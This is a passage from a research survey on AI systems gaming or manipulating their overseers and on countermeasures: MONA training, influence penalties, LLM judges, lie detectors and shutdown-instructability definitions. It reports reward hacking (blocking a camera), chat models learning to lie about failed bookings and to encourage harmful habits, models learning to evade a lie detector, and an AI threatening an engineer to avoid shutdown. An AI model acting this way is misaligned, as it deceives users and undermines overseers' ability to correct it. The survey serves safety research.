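The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. A camera points along the row that contains the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and get the reward twice.

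The approval came from the value function of an agent that does the task properly, so it accounted perfectly for where each move would lead. The researchers then added random noise to it and varied the number of steps over which the agent optimized. An agent with a horizon of one step never learned to block the camera, but agents with long horizons did. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon allowed it to perform strongly without cheating. Without any approval, agents with short horizons mostly failed at the task, although they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

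The researchers found the same contrast when they trained neural networks. A network that always blocked the camera at the start stopped doing so after training with MONA, so the method can work even when the agent has already found the trick.

A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some signalled their limits through the size of an opening bid. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training doesn't find every multi-step scheme that would increase reward, and the researchers had designed the other three environments to make such schemes easy to find.

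### Replacing perfect approval with learned approval

The perfect judge is the least realistic part of Camera Dropbox. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) built weaker judges. These include judges whose approval has random noise or a built-in error, and judges that use simple classifiers trained on examples. One classifier estimates the chance that a move belongs to the intended behaviour, another estimates the chance that it belongs to the cheat, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second. Some versions also calibrate the estimates, so that about 70% of the moves given a 70% chance of belonging to a behaviour do belong to it.

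Heath took the figures for the original comparison from the data the DeepMind team released. The last column shows the best run with learned approval.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

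None of the runs with learned approval went back to frequent cheating, but the agents hardly learned the task. The training budgets, from 768 to 3,072 steps, were hundreds of times smaller than the original ones, and most settings had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it anything. So the zero in the last column is very weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect judge. Longer training might have produced a competent agent, whether honest or cheating.

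### Approval that waits for the outcome

An overseer who finds it hard to predict how a step will turn out may be tempted to wait for the results before rating it. This can bring the whole problem back. In the running example, suppose the overseer rates the message only after both pieces of work, according to how pleased they are with the results. By then flattery has already influenced the overseer, so it averages 19 points against 14.8 for the report, even though the training still looks at only one step. The message can again affect the reward through the overseer's later state, because the approval now depends on that state.

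*MONA* tested a subtler version in the loan environment. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, because the copy never learned. Instead, it adapted to the copy and encoded nationality in a tone that the copy would respond to. The paper warns that the same problem can arise when overseers finish the task themselves to see how useful a step was, since the agent can nudge them towards completing the scheme.

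The researchers recommend that the overseer predict how useful a step will be without seeing what the agent does next. A more cautious overseer would approve only steps that fit a plan they could carry out themselves, which limits the agent more. Relying on a stronger predictor allows more strategies but is riskier. For instance, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

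For an agent that operates a computer, one of the researchers would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, to catch simple errors such as opening the wrong page. That seems reasonable for a click, but when the action is a message to the overseer, the immediate result includes its effect on the overseer's opinion.

Judging answers with hindsight makes raters harder to fool with one message but easier to fool with a series of them. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what an answer leads to, because a pleasing but bad answer looks worse once its consequences are visible. *MONA* argues that raters should instead judge by foresight, and that other methods should deal with misleading single answers.

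### What one-step training gives up

A method that teaches only what the overseer can foresee will miss good ideas whose value the overseer doesn't see in advance. The standard example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move badly, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it.

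How much performance this sacrifices depends on the overseer. The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight. If the approval reflects how well some expert would do from each resulting position, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better because recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of one. The researchers still expected MONA to earn less observed reward than ordinary training in most cases. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose failures developers could mostly still notice and correct.

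In an online discussion of *MONA*, one reader asked whether a computer-using agent trained this way would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. A researcher on the team replied that mistaken approval tends to correct itself. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table, the next sensible action is to go back, and the overseer can approve that. The agent might be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Steps could also be larger than single clicks, perhaps a hundred clicks each. This is a good answer for a weak agent and an overseer who notices when things have gone wrong, but it helps less if the agent is good at hiding problems.

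The same reader asked why companies weren't already training agents like this if it worked. The researcher answered that companies miss plenty of useful ideas, and that they had little to gain because serious reward hacking was rare at the time.

Another reader asked whether the overseer model could just choose the actions itself. The team replied that the true score rose during training in both language-model environments, so the agent had learned to do something that an untrained copy of the same model didn't. They conceded that the comparison was unfair for the programming task, because they had told the agent, but not the judge, to be a bad programmer.

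Later work on long agent tasks offers indirect evidence about what one-step training might lose. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training over many turns mainly helps agents carry out long tasks and recover from errors, rather than choose better single actions. The advantage shrank or reversed when the agent had fewer turns. An overseer can approve a recovery from a visible error, as in the restaurant example, but it is less clear that rating each step separately would teach an agent to keep a long task on course.

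*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a method that gives a language model a partly finished coding session and trains it only on writing the next program. The method beat two others that trained over several turns, and it raised the success rates of two 8-billion-parameter models by up to 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points. Coding suits one-step training unusually well because running a program immediately shows how good it is. The models also learned to exploit rewards within a session, and the researchers had to alter some training sessions to reduce this.

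*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trained conversational agents one turn at a time with a reward for progress towards a final goal, and reports that they followed consistent long-term strategies. When the training examples came only from fixed points in the conversations, the score for reaching the goal on the harder tasks fell from 7.85 to 7.12. The goals in such tasks often depend on what the other speaker agrees to, so an overseer who used this reward as approval would partly be rewarding the agent for influencing that speaker at each turn.

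None of these methods is MONA, and no published experiment appears to have tested MONA itself on a long agent task. The DeepMind team tried more realistic settings at the start of the project, but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. They expected that this had since become easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects.

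## Penalizing influence that a model or a judge detects

One-step training still rewards a message that sways the overseer while they read it. Designers can instead measure how much an AI influences people and subtract that from its reward, or discard training examples in which the influence looks wrong. Both methods require a way to detect the influence, and researchers have tried predictive models of users, classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, and language models as judges.

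### Forecasting how users will change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that when a company chooses a recommender, it also chooses how its users will change, so it should forecast that change before deploying the system.

The company can see which items the system offered and which ones people picked, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on these histories to estimate a user's preferences at the next step. They use an assumed rule for how people choose to turn the estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and train the network by comparing that prediction with the actual pick. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they use the network to simulate a user's pick from the new recommender's offers, add the pick to the history, and repeat.

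The penalty also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues list a few changes they trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalize departures from them, without trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change. Another is the change that would happen if the recommender showed items at random, a rough substitute for how people's tastes would develop if they could see everything.

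Write r(u) for the value of the chosen items to someone with preferences u. The distance from a safe shift is the sum over time of

E[ r(actual preferences) − r(safe preferences) ].

This is large when the items please users as they have become but would not have pleased them as they would have been. In training, the recommender maximizes the expected value of

r(actual) + ν₁ r(initial) + ν₂ r(under random recommendations),

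where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The last two terms work like counterfactual reward functions, but the first still rewards engagement from users the system has changed.

### The penalty in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that suit what the system offers. In two regions of preference space, users choose more predictably, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving them there. The table gives total scores over an interaction, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. The penalized version weights all three terms equally.

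| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users' preferences to one spot and eventually showed them items they would not have valued before. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe shifts, but engagement fell by almost 30%. The better scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since the recommender trained on them.

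Those figures depend on exact knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned network instead, for both training and evaluation, the penalized recommender still scored higher. But for the unpenalized recommender, which most needed watching, the network estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized recommender was off by less than 3%.

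These tests involved no real people, because nobody can check a forecast against a real person's hidden preferences. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the method penalizes the system for harmless changes, and that they wouldn't want a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

If silence replaces random recommendations in the running example, both safe shifts leave the overseer at setting 1. The assistant then maximizes the observed reward plus twice the reward that setting 1 would give for the same work.

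| Message | Observed reward | Value by setting 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| True report | 2.6 | 5 | 12.6 |
| Flattery | 9.5 | 5 | 19.5 |

The penalty stops the assistant from idling, and the assistant now does project 1 in every case. Even after a successful report, project 1 totals 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, while project 2 totals only 8 + 1 + 1 = 10. Flattery is still the assistant's best message because a lax overseer gives 10 for project 1 too.

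### Language models trained on user ratings

A conversation can change someone in far more ways than a list of articles can, and most work on language models has used judges instead of forecasts. That work started from a demonstration of the problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on feedback from another language model that played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, retrained the model on them, and collected new conversations.

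Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy chats, users wanted approval for habits such as gambling or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
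- In advice chats, users were undecided about something risky and enjoyed it if they went ahead, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with any view, however extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues made most therapy users sensible. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the others proper advice. Its notes on each user's character described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the colour preference instead. When the opening information was identical, it could only use the conversation to tell users apart, and it behaved harmfully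 with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming rather than tampering, because the model mostly exploits flaws in how people already rate replies and doesn't change their standards. Several of the earlier definitions therefore don't cover it. The therapy chats consisted of a single reply, so one-step training would reward the same encouragement. A frozen, accurate model of a susceptible user would also reward it.

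The study's main weakness is that its users are simulated, and the researchers concede that a tool that always fails and risks that always turn out pleasantly are unrealistic. But some evidence from real users is consistent with the study's results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites one study in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models, and another in which users rated real conversations favourably even though their beliefs, values or actions had become less aligned with reality.

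### Filtering the ratings with a judge

Williams and colleagues first tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In therapy chats, this barely helped, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but those tests had missed most of the harm. A model that manipulated 2% of its users scored the same as the original model.

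Next they had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and in booking chats it led to subtler behaviour. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge could see every failed booking attempt, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

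The filter failed in two ways. In booking and advice chats, the judge missed a lot of subtle steering. In therapy and political chats, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them from the borderline ones that remained. A likely reason is that user ratings determined which of these were reinforced, and the highest ratings went to those closest to what the judge would have vetoed. This selection can give the model an incentive to become more harmful even when the judge is right about nearly every conversation.

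### A disputed result with human evaluators

Shortly before, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to check the results. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

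| Task | Wrong verdicts before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They spent at least as much time on it as before, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. The question-answering models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model, whose training reward had depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

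Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the question task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. A model without that information can still earn reward by giving answers that sound right. When they reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer base model and small fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared. When they also corrected the main bugs, training appeared to greatly improve accuracy.

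Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions, so for the other two they offer criticism of the setup but no new results. They don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But the failed replication weakens the case that ordinary training already has this effect. Williams and colleagues had cited the human experiment to support their results with simulated users, so the failed replication affects that study too. Micah Carroll worked on both that study and the critique.

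When people can't check an answer and the model can't find the right one, training the model on their approval teaches it to persuade them. This situation may become common as models take on work their overseers can't follow.

### When a detector teaches honesty and when it teaches evasion

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which a judge reading the text cannot see. They built about 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the instructions. They trained the classifier on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

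Two kinds of simulated rater gave the labels. A cheap rater slightly prefers lies, because they sound better. When the detector goes off, the answer goes to an expensive rater who sees through it. A truthful answer is worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share q of lies and the model can't predict which ones, lying earns on average

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

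This is better than telling the truth only if q is below one third, so a mediocre detector should be enough.

Some models learned by trial and error, with a method that has the model write several answers and reinforces the better ones. More than 85% of their answers were lies once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the training data. A calculation that assumes the model lies at random fails here, because the model found the kinds of lies that the detector missed. In one run, the detector caught 57% of the lies in the data, and 93% of the trained model's answers were lies. In another, the detector caught 95%, and only 8% of the answers were lies.

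Models trained on a fixed set of answer pairs lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, probably because they never tried out lies of their own. Honesty also depended on how strongly training held the model close to an honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong constraint kept the model almost entirely honest, while a weak one let it produce undetected lies about 90% of the time. With the weakest constraint, every answer followed the same odd template, which opened with a note about responding with caution.

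Lies are relatively easy to detect in this setting because a lie is a statement that contradicts the instructions. Manipulation can consist entirely of true statements, so it is harder to label examples for training a detector. Cundy and Gleave also suspect that larger models will learn to evade the detector from fewer missed lies, although detectors tend to improve with model size too.

In the running example, suppose a judge flags flattery 80% of the time and the true report 5% of the time, and each flag subtracts 10 points. Flattery is then worth 9.5 − 8 = 1.5, the report 7.4 − 0.5 = 6.9, and silence 5, so the assistant sends the report. No penalty on distance from a baseline, including the one Harms proposed, produced this result, because those penalties measure how far the overseer moves and not how the message moved them. But if the assistant finds a style of flattery that works equally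 well and is flagged only 10% of the time, that style is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and the assistant flatters again.

### Testing the rater

Instead of inspecting the model's replies, a developer can check whether a rater's judgment is still sound. *Bait* (2026) does this for rewards that users supply themselves. The method slips harmful replies into the group that the reward source scores, and calculates

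δ = average reward of the bait − average reward of the other replies.

If δ is zero or more, it treats the reward source as harmful and replaces the rewards with ones that penalize learning from that group.

This check would catch both kinds of flattered overseer in the running example. A lax overseer gives 10 points to everything, including idling, so δ is 0. An overseer who has come to like flattery while reading it rates the flattery 4, silence 0 and the report 2, so δ is 4 − 1 = 3. The check could also identify the 2% of users who are susceptible, whose ratings barely affect an average over everyone.

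But the bait has to resemble the manipulation the model will learn, and developers may not know in advance what that will be. When a person gives the reward, someone also has to deliberately show that person manipulative messages.

### Manipulative wording and its effect on people

A judge that looks for manipulative wording is useful only if the wording is related to the influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) compared the two in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics for a hidden goal. In others, they gave it the goal without suggesting these tactics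 and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, they measured how participants' opinions had changed and offered them choices that seemed to involve real money.

A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the conversing model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it didn't. Both kinds of conversation changed opinions about policy more than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition, but their effects didn't differ significantly from each other. A penalty on these tactics could have removed most of them without making the model measurably less influential.

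Some of that influence may have been ordinary argument, which a good penalty should leave alone. The tactics seemed to matter more in other areas. Explicit instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's views on investments and reversing their views on supplements. Still, Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict how well it succeeds, so developers have to measure the two separately. They also found that results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A detector tuned on one population may therefore miss tactics that work on another.

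Damage that builds up slowly is even harder to detect in the text. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI agents wears down the attention and skill people need to oversee them. This could happen even if every reply were helpful and honest, so a judge would find no individual reply to flag.

### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave and train it to follow the text, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether such training carries over to new situations. It uses fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, an AI about to be shut down can threaten to reveal an engineer's affair. This is influence on an overseer, though by threat rather than persuasion.

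Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples by giving the model extra instructions, for instance to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. In these examples, the model more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

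Another drawback of training on the test scenarios is that it improved the test results without improving the model on a separate, broader audit, so it made misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere. It worked better to train on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with the constitution, so the model itself is never tempted. This matched the best results with about a twenty-eighth of the data and produced the model that did best on the broader audit. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

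In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

These results show good generalization, but they don't settle whether it extends to manipulation. The tests contain blatant misconduct that a model can recognize as wrong, whereas much flattery looks like kindness. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained therapy model to reason before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as being for the user's own good.

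The later reinforcement learning also didn't reward the behaviour that the principles forbid. The simulated-user experiments did reward such behaviour, and a safety-trained model adopted it within a few rounds. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards when training encourages this. Written principles can give a model a better starting point, but developers still have to make sure that later training doesn't reward it for abandoning them.

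### Keeping a detector out of training

Whenever a detector affects training, the model gains from any influence the detector misses. The penalized agent in REALab learned to evade its detector, and the booking model did much the same in the text it wrote. Better detectors leave fewer gaps, but a capable model can still exploit a single gap if it finds one.

One response is to keep at least one detector for evaluation only, which Cundy and Gleave recommend even to developers who train with another detector. In their experiments, many of the lies that scored below the training threshold still scored higher than honest answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms. The evaluation detector has to be kept strictly separate from training, because a team that adjusts its training until that detector stops flagging the model is also optimizing against it, though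 more slowly.

A detector that wasn't used in training can fail for other reasons. Wen and colleagues trained a probe on their model's internal activity, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had been nearly perfectly accurate on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues' probe may have failed because their model's internal activity contained no sign that its programs were wrong.

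Uesato and colleagues gave another reply for REALab, which is to combine detection with training that doesn't reward the influence. A TI-ignoring assistant values all three messages at 5. Suppose a poor judge flags only 10% of flattery and each flag takes away 10 points. Flattery then scores 4, so the assistant avoids it. If the assistant found a style of flattery that the judge never flags, it would score 5, the same as silence, so the assistant gains nothing by searching for one. With the same judge, the standard assistant still values flattery at 8.5, well above the other messages.

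A weak detector can therefore be enough once the incentive is gone, although this combination does not appear to have been tested in any published experiment on language models that talk to people. The penalty again discourages true reports. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of them, the report scores 4.5, and the assistant stays silent.

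## Definitions based on what the overseer can still do

A detector needs examples of manipulation, and the incentive-based definitions need a causal model of the AI's objective. Several researchers instead define non-manipulation by the control the overseer keeps. On this approach, an AI's reasons don't matter as long as the overseer can still stop it, redirect it or get what they want.

### The shutdown problem

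Carey and Everitt's definition covers a single request to shut down. The AI first makes a decision that may influence the person. The person then makes a request H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The AI makes a second decision, after which it has either shut down (S = 0) or not. S = 0 also requires any helpers the AI has created to stop, so an AI that tries to obey can still fail if it earlier built helpers that ignore commands. U is the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

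A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions. I is the information the person has when making the request, and U(S=0) is the utility that would follow a shutdown.

- Obedience: P( S = 0 | do(H = 0) ) = 1. The AI shuts down whenever the person asks, including in situations where the person would not in fact have asked.
- Vigilance: if E[ U | I ] < E[ U(S=0) | I ], then H = 0. The person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing is worse than stopping. They may also ask when it isn't needed.
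- Caution: E[ U(S=0) ] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does no harm on average. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant person has no reason to stop an AI they can't do without.

Carey and Everitt's example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. Some users value the conversation and others don't. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that users don't ask it to stop, and open a new chat window if they do. A chatbot that doesn't interfere with users' judgment and obeys them has an expected utility of 1/2. This is the result, for example, if utility is 1 for a conversation the user values, −1 for one they don't and 0 for a shutdown, and both kinds of user are equally common.

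The three conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. The proof divides the situations the person might face into two groups:

1. In some situations, shutting down is better than continuing, given what the person knows. A vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so the person gets exactly the utility of a shutdown.
2. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, because otherwise they would belong to the first group.

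Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U(S=0)], and caution makes the right side at least 0. In the chatbot example, users who dislike the conversation end it and get 0 instead of −1, while the others get 1, so the average is 1/2. If the chatbot ignored every request to end the conversation, the average would be 0.

### Manipulation the conditions allow

These conditions target an AI that uses threats, deception or silence to avoid being shut down. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI can meet them and still manipulate people in other ways. It may change the person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make leaving it running worthwhile. For instance, it might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate the person into being vigilant.

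In the running example, suppose that running the assistant subtracts 1 point and that shutting it down is worth 0. By the standards of setting 1, project 1 is then worth 4, project 2 is worth 0 and idling is worth −1. Continuing is worth 4 after silence and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 after the true report, so neither requires a shutdown. After flattery, continuing is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5. A vigilant overseer would stop the assistant, but a lax one is delighted by the flattery and lets it run. So flattery fails the test, while silence and the true report pass.

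This result is better than those of most earlier definitions, but it depends on the running cost. Without it, continuing after flattery is worth 0.5, and flattery passes too. The definition compares the AI with no AI, not with an honest one, so it accepts an assistant that flatters its overseer and then does almost nothing, provided the running cost is low enough. The result also depends on using setting 1 as the overseer's real utility. By the lax overseer's own standards, idling is worth 9 after costs, so there is no reason to stop.

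The definition also allows more silence than Carey and Everitt suggest. Suppose project 1 is normally worth 5, but one time in ten it has a hidden fault that makes it worth −20. If the assistant never mentions faults, the overseer can only go by the average, which is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. A vigilant overseer can therefore let the assistant continue. Warnings would raise the average to 4.5 by letting the overseer stop the project when it is faulty, but the definition doesn't require them, because vigilance is defined relative to the information the overseer happens to have.

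### An algorithm that needs the person's true values

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any reward function R subject to the three conditions. If some policy meets the conditions, the algorithm finds one that does. This guarantee doesn't assume vigilance, unlike their guarantees for indifferent agents.

To run the algorithm, designers would need to know, for every policy, how likely the AI is to obey and how likely the person is to stay vigilant. They would also need the person's true utility function, because vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of it. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who had this function could build an AI to maximize it, and would have much less use for instructions. An AI that accepts correction is also supposed to protect people from mistakes in this kind of input.

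They therefore treat the definition as a target for methods that need less information. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer, or the AI could learn to describe the consequences of its plans. Penalties on large or irreversible effects could approximate caution. The definition requires that people stay vigilant with probability one, and nobody has shown that any of these methods achieves that.

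### Goals the overseer might have had

A person's true values are less important if the AI would serve them whatever their values were. In 2020 the AI researcher Alexander Turner proposed a test of this kind, called non-obstruction. Choose a set of goals the person might have. For each goal P, let V(P, on) be how well the person can achieve P with the AI switched on, and V(P, off) how well they can achieve it without the AI. The AI is non-obstructive for the set if

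V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every P in the set.

Suppose an overseer working alone gets half the value of either project, and the overseer might hold the standards of setting 1 or setting 2. The table scores each assistant by the standards the overseer started with.

| Assistant | Overseer who starts at setting 1 | Overseer who starts at setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 2.5 | 4 |
| Does the project the overseer asks for | 5 | 8 |
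| Always does project 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Flatters, then idles if the flattery works | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the assistant that does as it's told is non-obstructive. The one that always does project 1 is excellent for the first overseer but leaves the second worse off than with no assistant.

The true report is harder to classify. If it changes what the first overseer ultimately wants, it scores 1.8 by the original standards, which is below 2.5, so it counts as obstruction. If the overseer always wanted the more useful project and was wrong about which one that was, the report helps them reach the same goal. Turner's example of manipulation is an AI that gets someone to buy blue shoes whatever preferences they started with. With legitimate persuasion, the purchase still depends on what the buyer wants. Using this distinction requires separating a person's goals from their beliefs about how to reach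 them.

Turner offered non-obstruction as a way of analysing AI systems, not as something to program into them. Applying the definition requires knowing how a person would pursue goals they don't have. It also depends on what would happen without the AI, so a harmful AI can satisfy the definition if some other AI would have ruined everything anyway. Some goals have to be left out, since any AI that is switched on obstructs the goal of never switching one on.

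Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves vigilance intact. For one direction of the proof, they take any lapse in obedience or vigilance, however rare, and consider a person for whom it would be extremely harmful. This is why their conditions must hold with certainty. Caution isn't part of the equivalence, so an AI that has made itself indispensable can be non-obstructive.

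The theorem also shows a flaw in an AI that serves people by outguessing them. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they say. It shuts down exactly when users would want it to. But a user who comes to care only about being obeyed gets −1 from this chatbot and would get 0 from a shutdown.

### Counting the corrections that get through

Turner also tried to measure how far a person can change an AI's policy. The measure is

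max I( person's policy now ; AI's policy later ),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the person is capable of following. If the person can reliably install any one of four policies, the measure is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the AI disables the controls, or arranges things so that every attempt at correction installs the same policy, it is 0.

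Suppose the assistant is set to do project 1 and the overseer can either leave it alone or reprogram it to do project 2. With a working control panel, the measure is 1 bit. If flattery stops nine out of ten attempts to reprogram the assistant, whatever the overseer intended, the measure falls to log₂(1 + 0.1 × 0.9⁹), or about 0.05 bits. The true report leaves the measure at 1 bit, provided the overseer can read it and reprogram the assistant either way.

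The definition depends mostly on that last condition. In Turner's toy example, manipulation overrides the person with a fixed probability, while persuasion works only on people who let it. The example assumes this distinction, so an analyst still has to decide whether a real message is manipulation or persuasion.

An AI can also score highly while behaving terribly. An AI that always installs the opposite of what the person asks for scores as well as an obedient one, because its later policy carries just as much information about the request. An AI that follows its new instructions faithfully after killing the person who gave them scores just as well. Turner warned that the measure was hard to compute and unsafe for a capable AI to maximize.

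### Whether the person's values still steer the outcome

Max Harms, whose comparison with a null policy came up earlier, wanted a measure that would count an AI's obedience only if the person's actions really made the difference. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. Let d(v′, v) be the outcome when a person who really has values v′ acts as someone with values v would. The person's power is

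E[ v(d(v′, v)) ] − E[ v(d(v′, v′)) ].

The first term is high if the world follows the person's actions even when those actions don't match what the person wants. The second term subtracts what someone with values v would get if the world served an unrelated set of values.

Harms's example is a queen named Alice, who gives pizza a value of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other two dishes. Her meals are then worth 44.5 on average, compared with 13.3 for a dish chosen for someone with random tastes, so her power is about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57. But if they read her body language and always bring her favourite, her power is 0 because her orders have no effect.

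The measure also falls to 0 if an AI makes everyone order pizza regardless of their tastes, so it detects manipulation of people's actions. It doesn't detect manipulation of their values, because v comes from a fixed distribution. Otherwise, an AI could raise the score by making people's values more random, so Harms fixed the distribution and intended the penalty for departing from the null policy to protect people's values.

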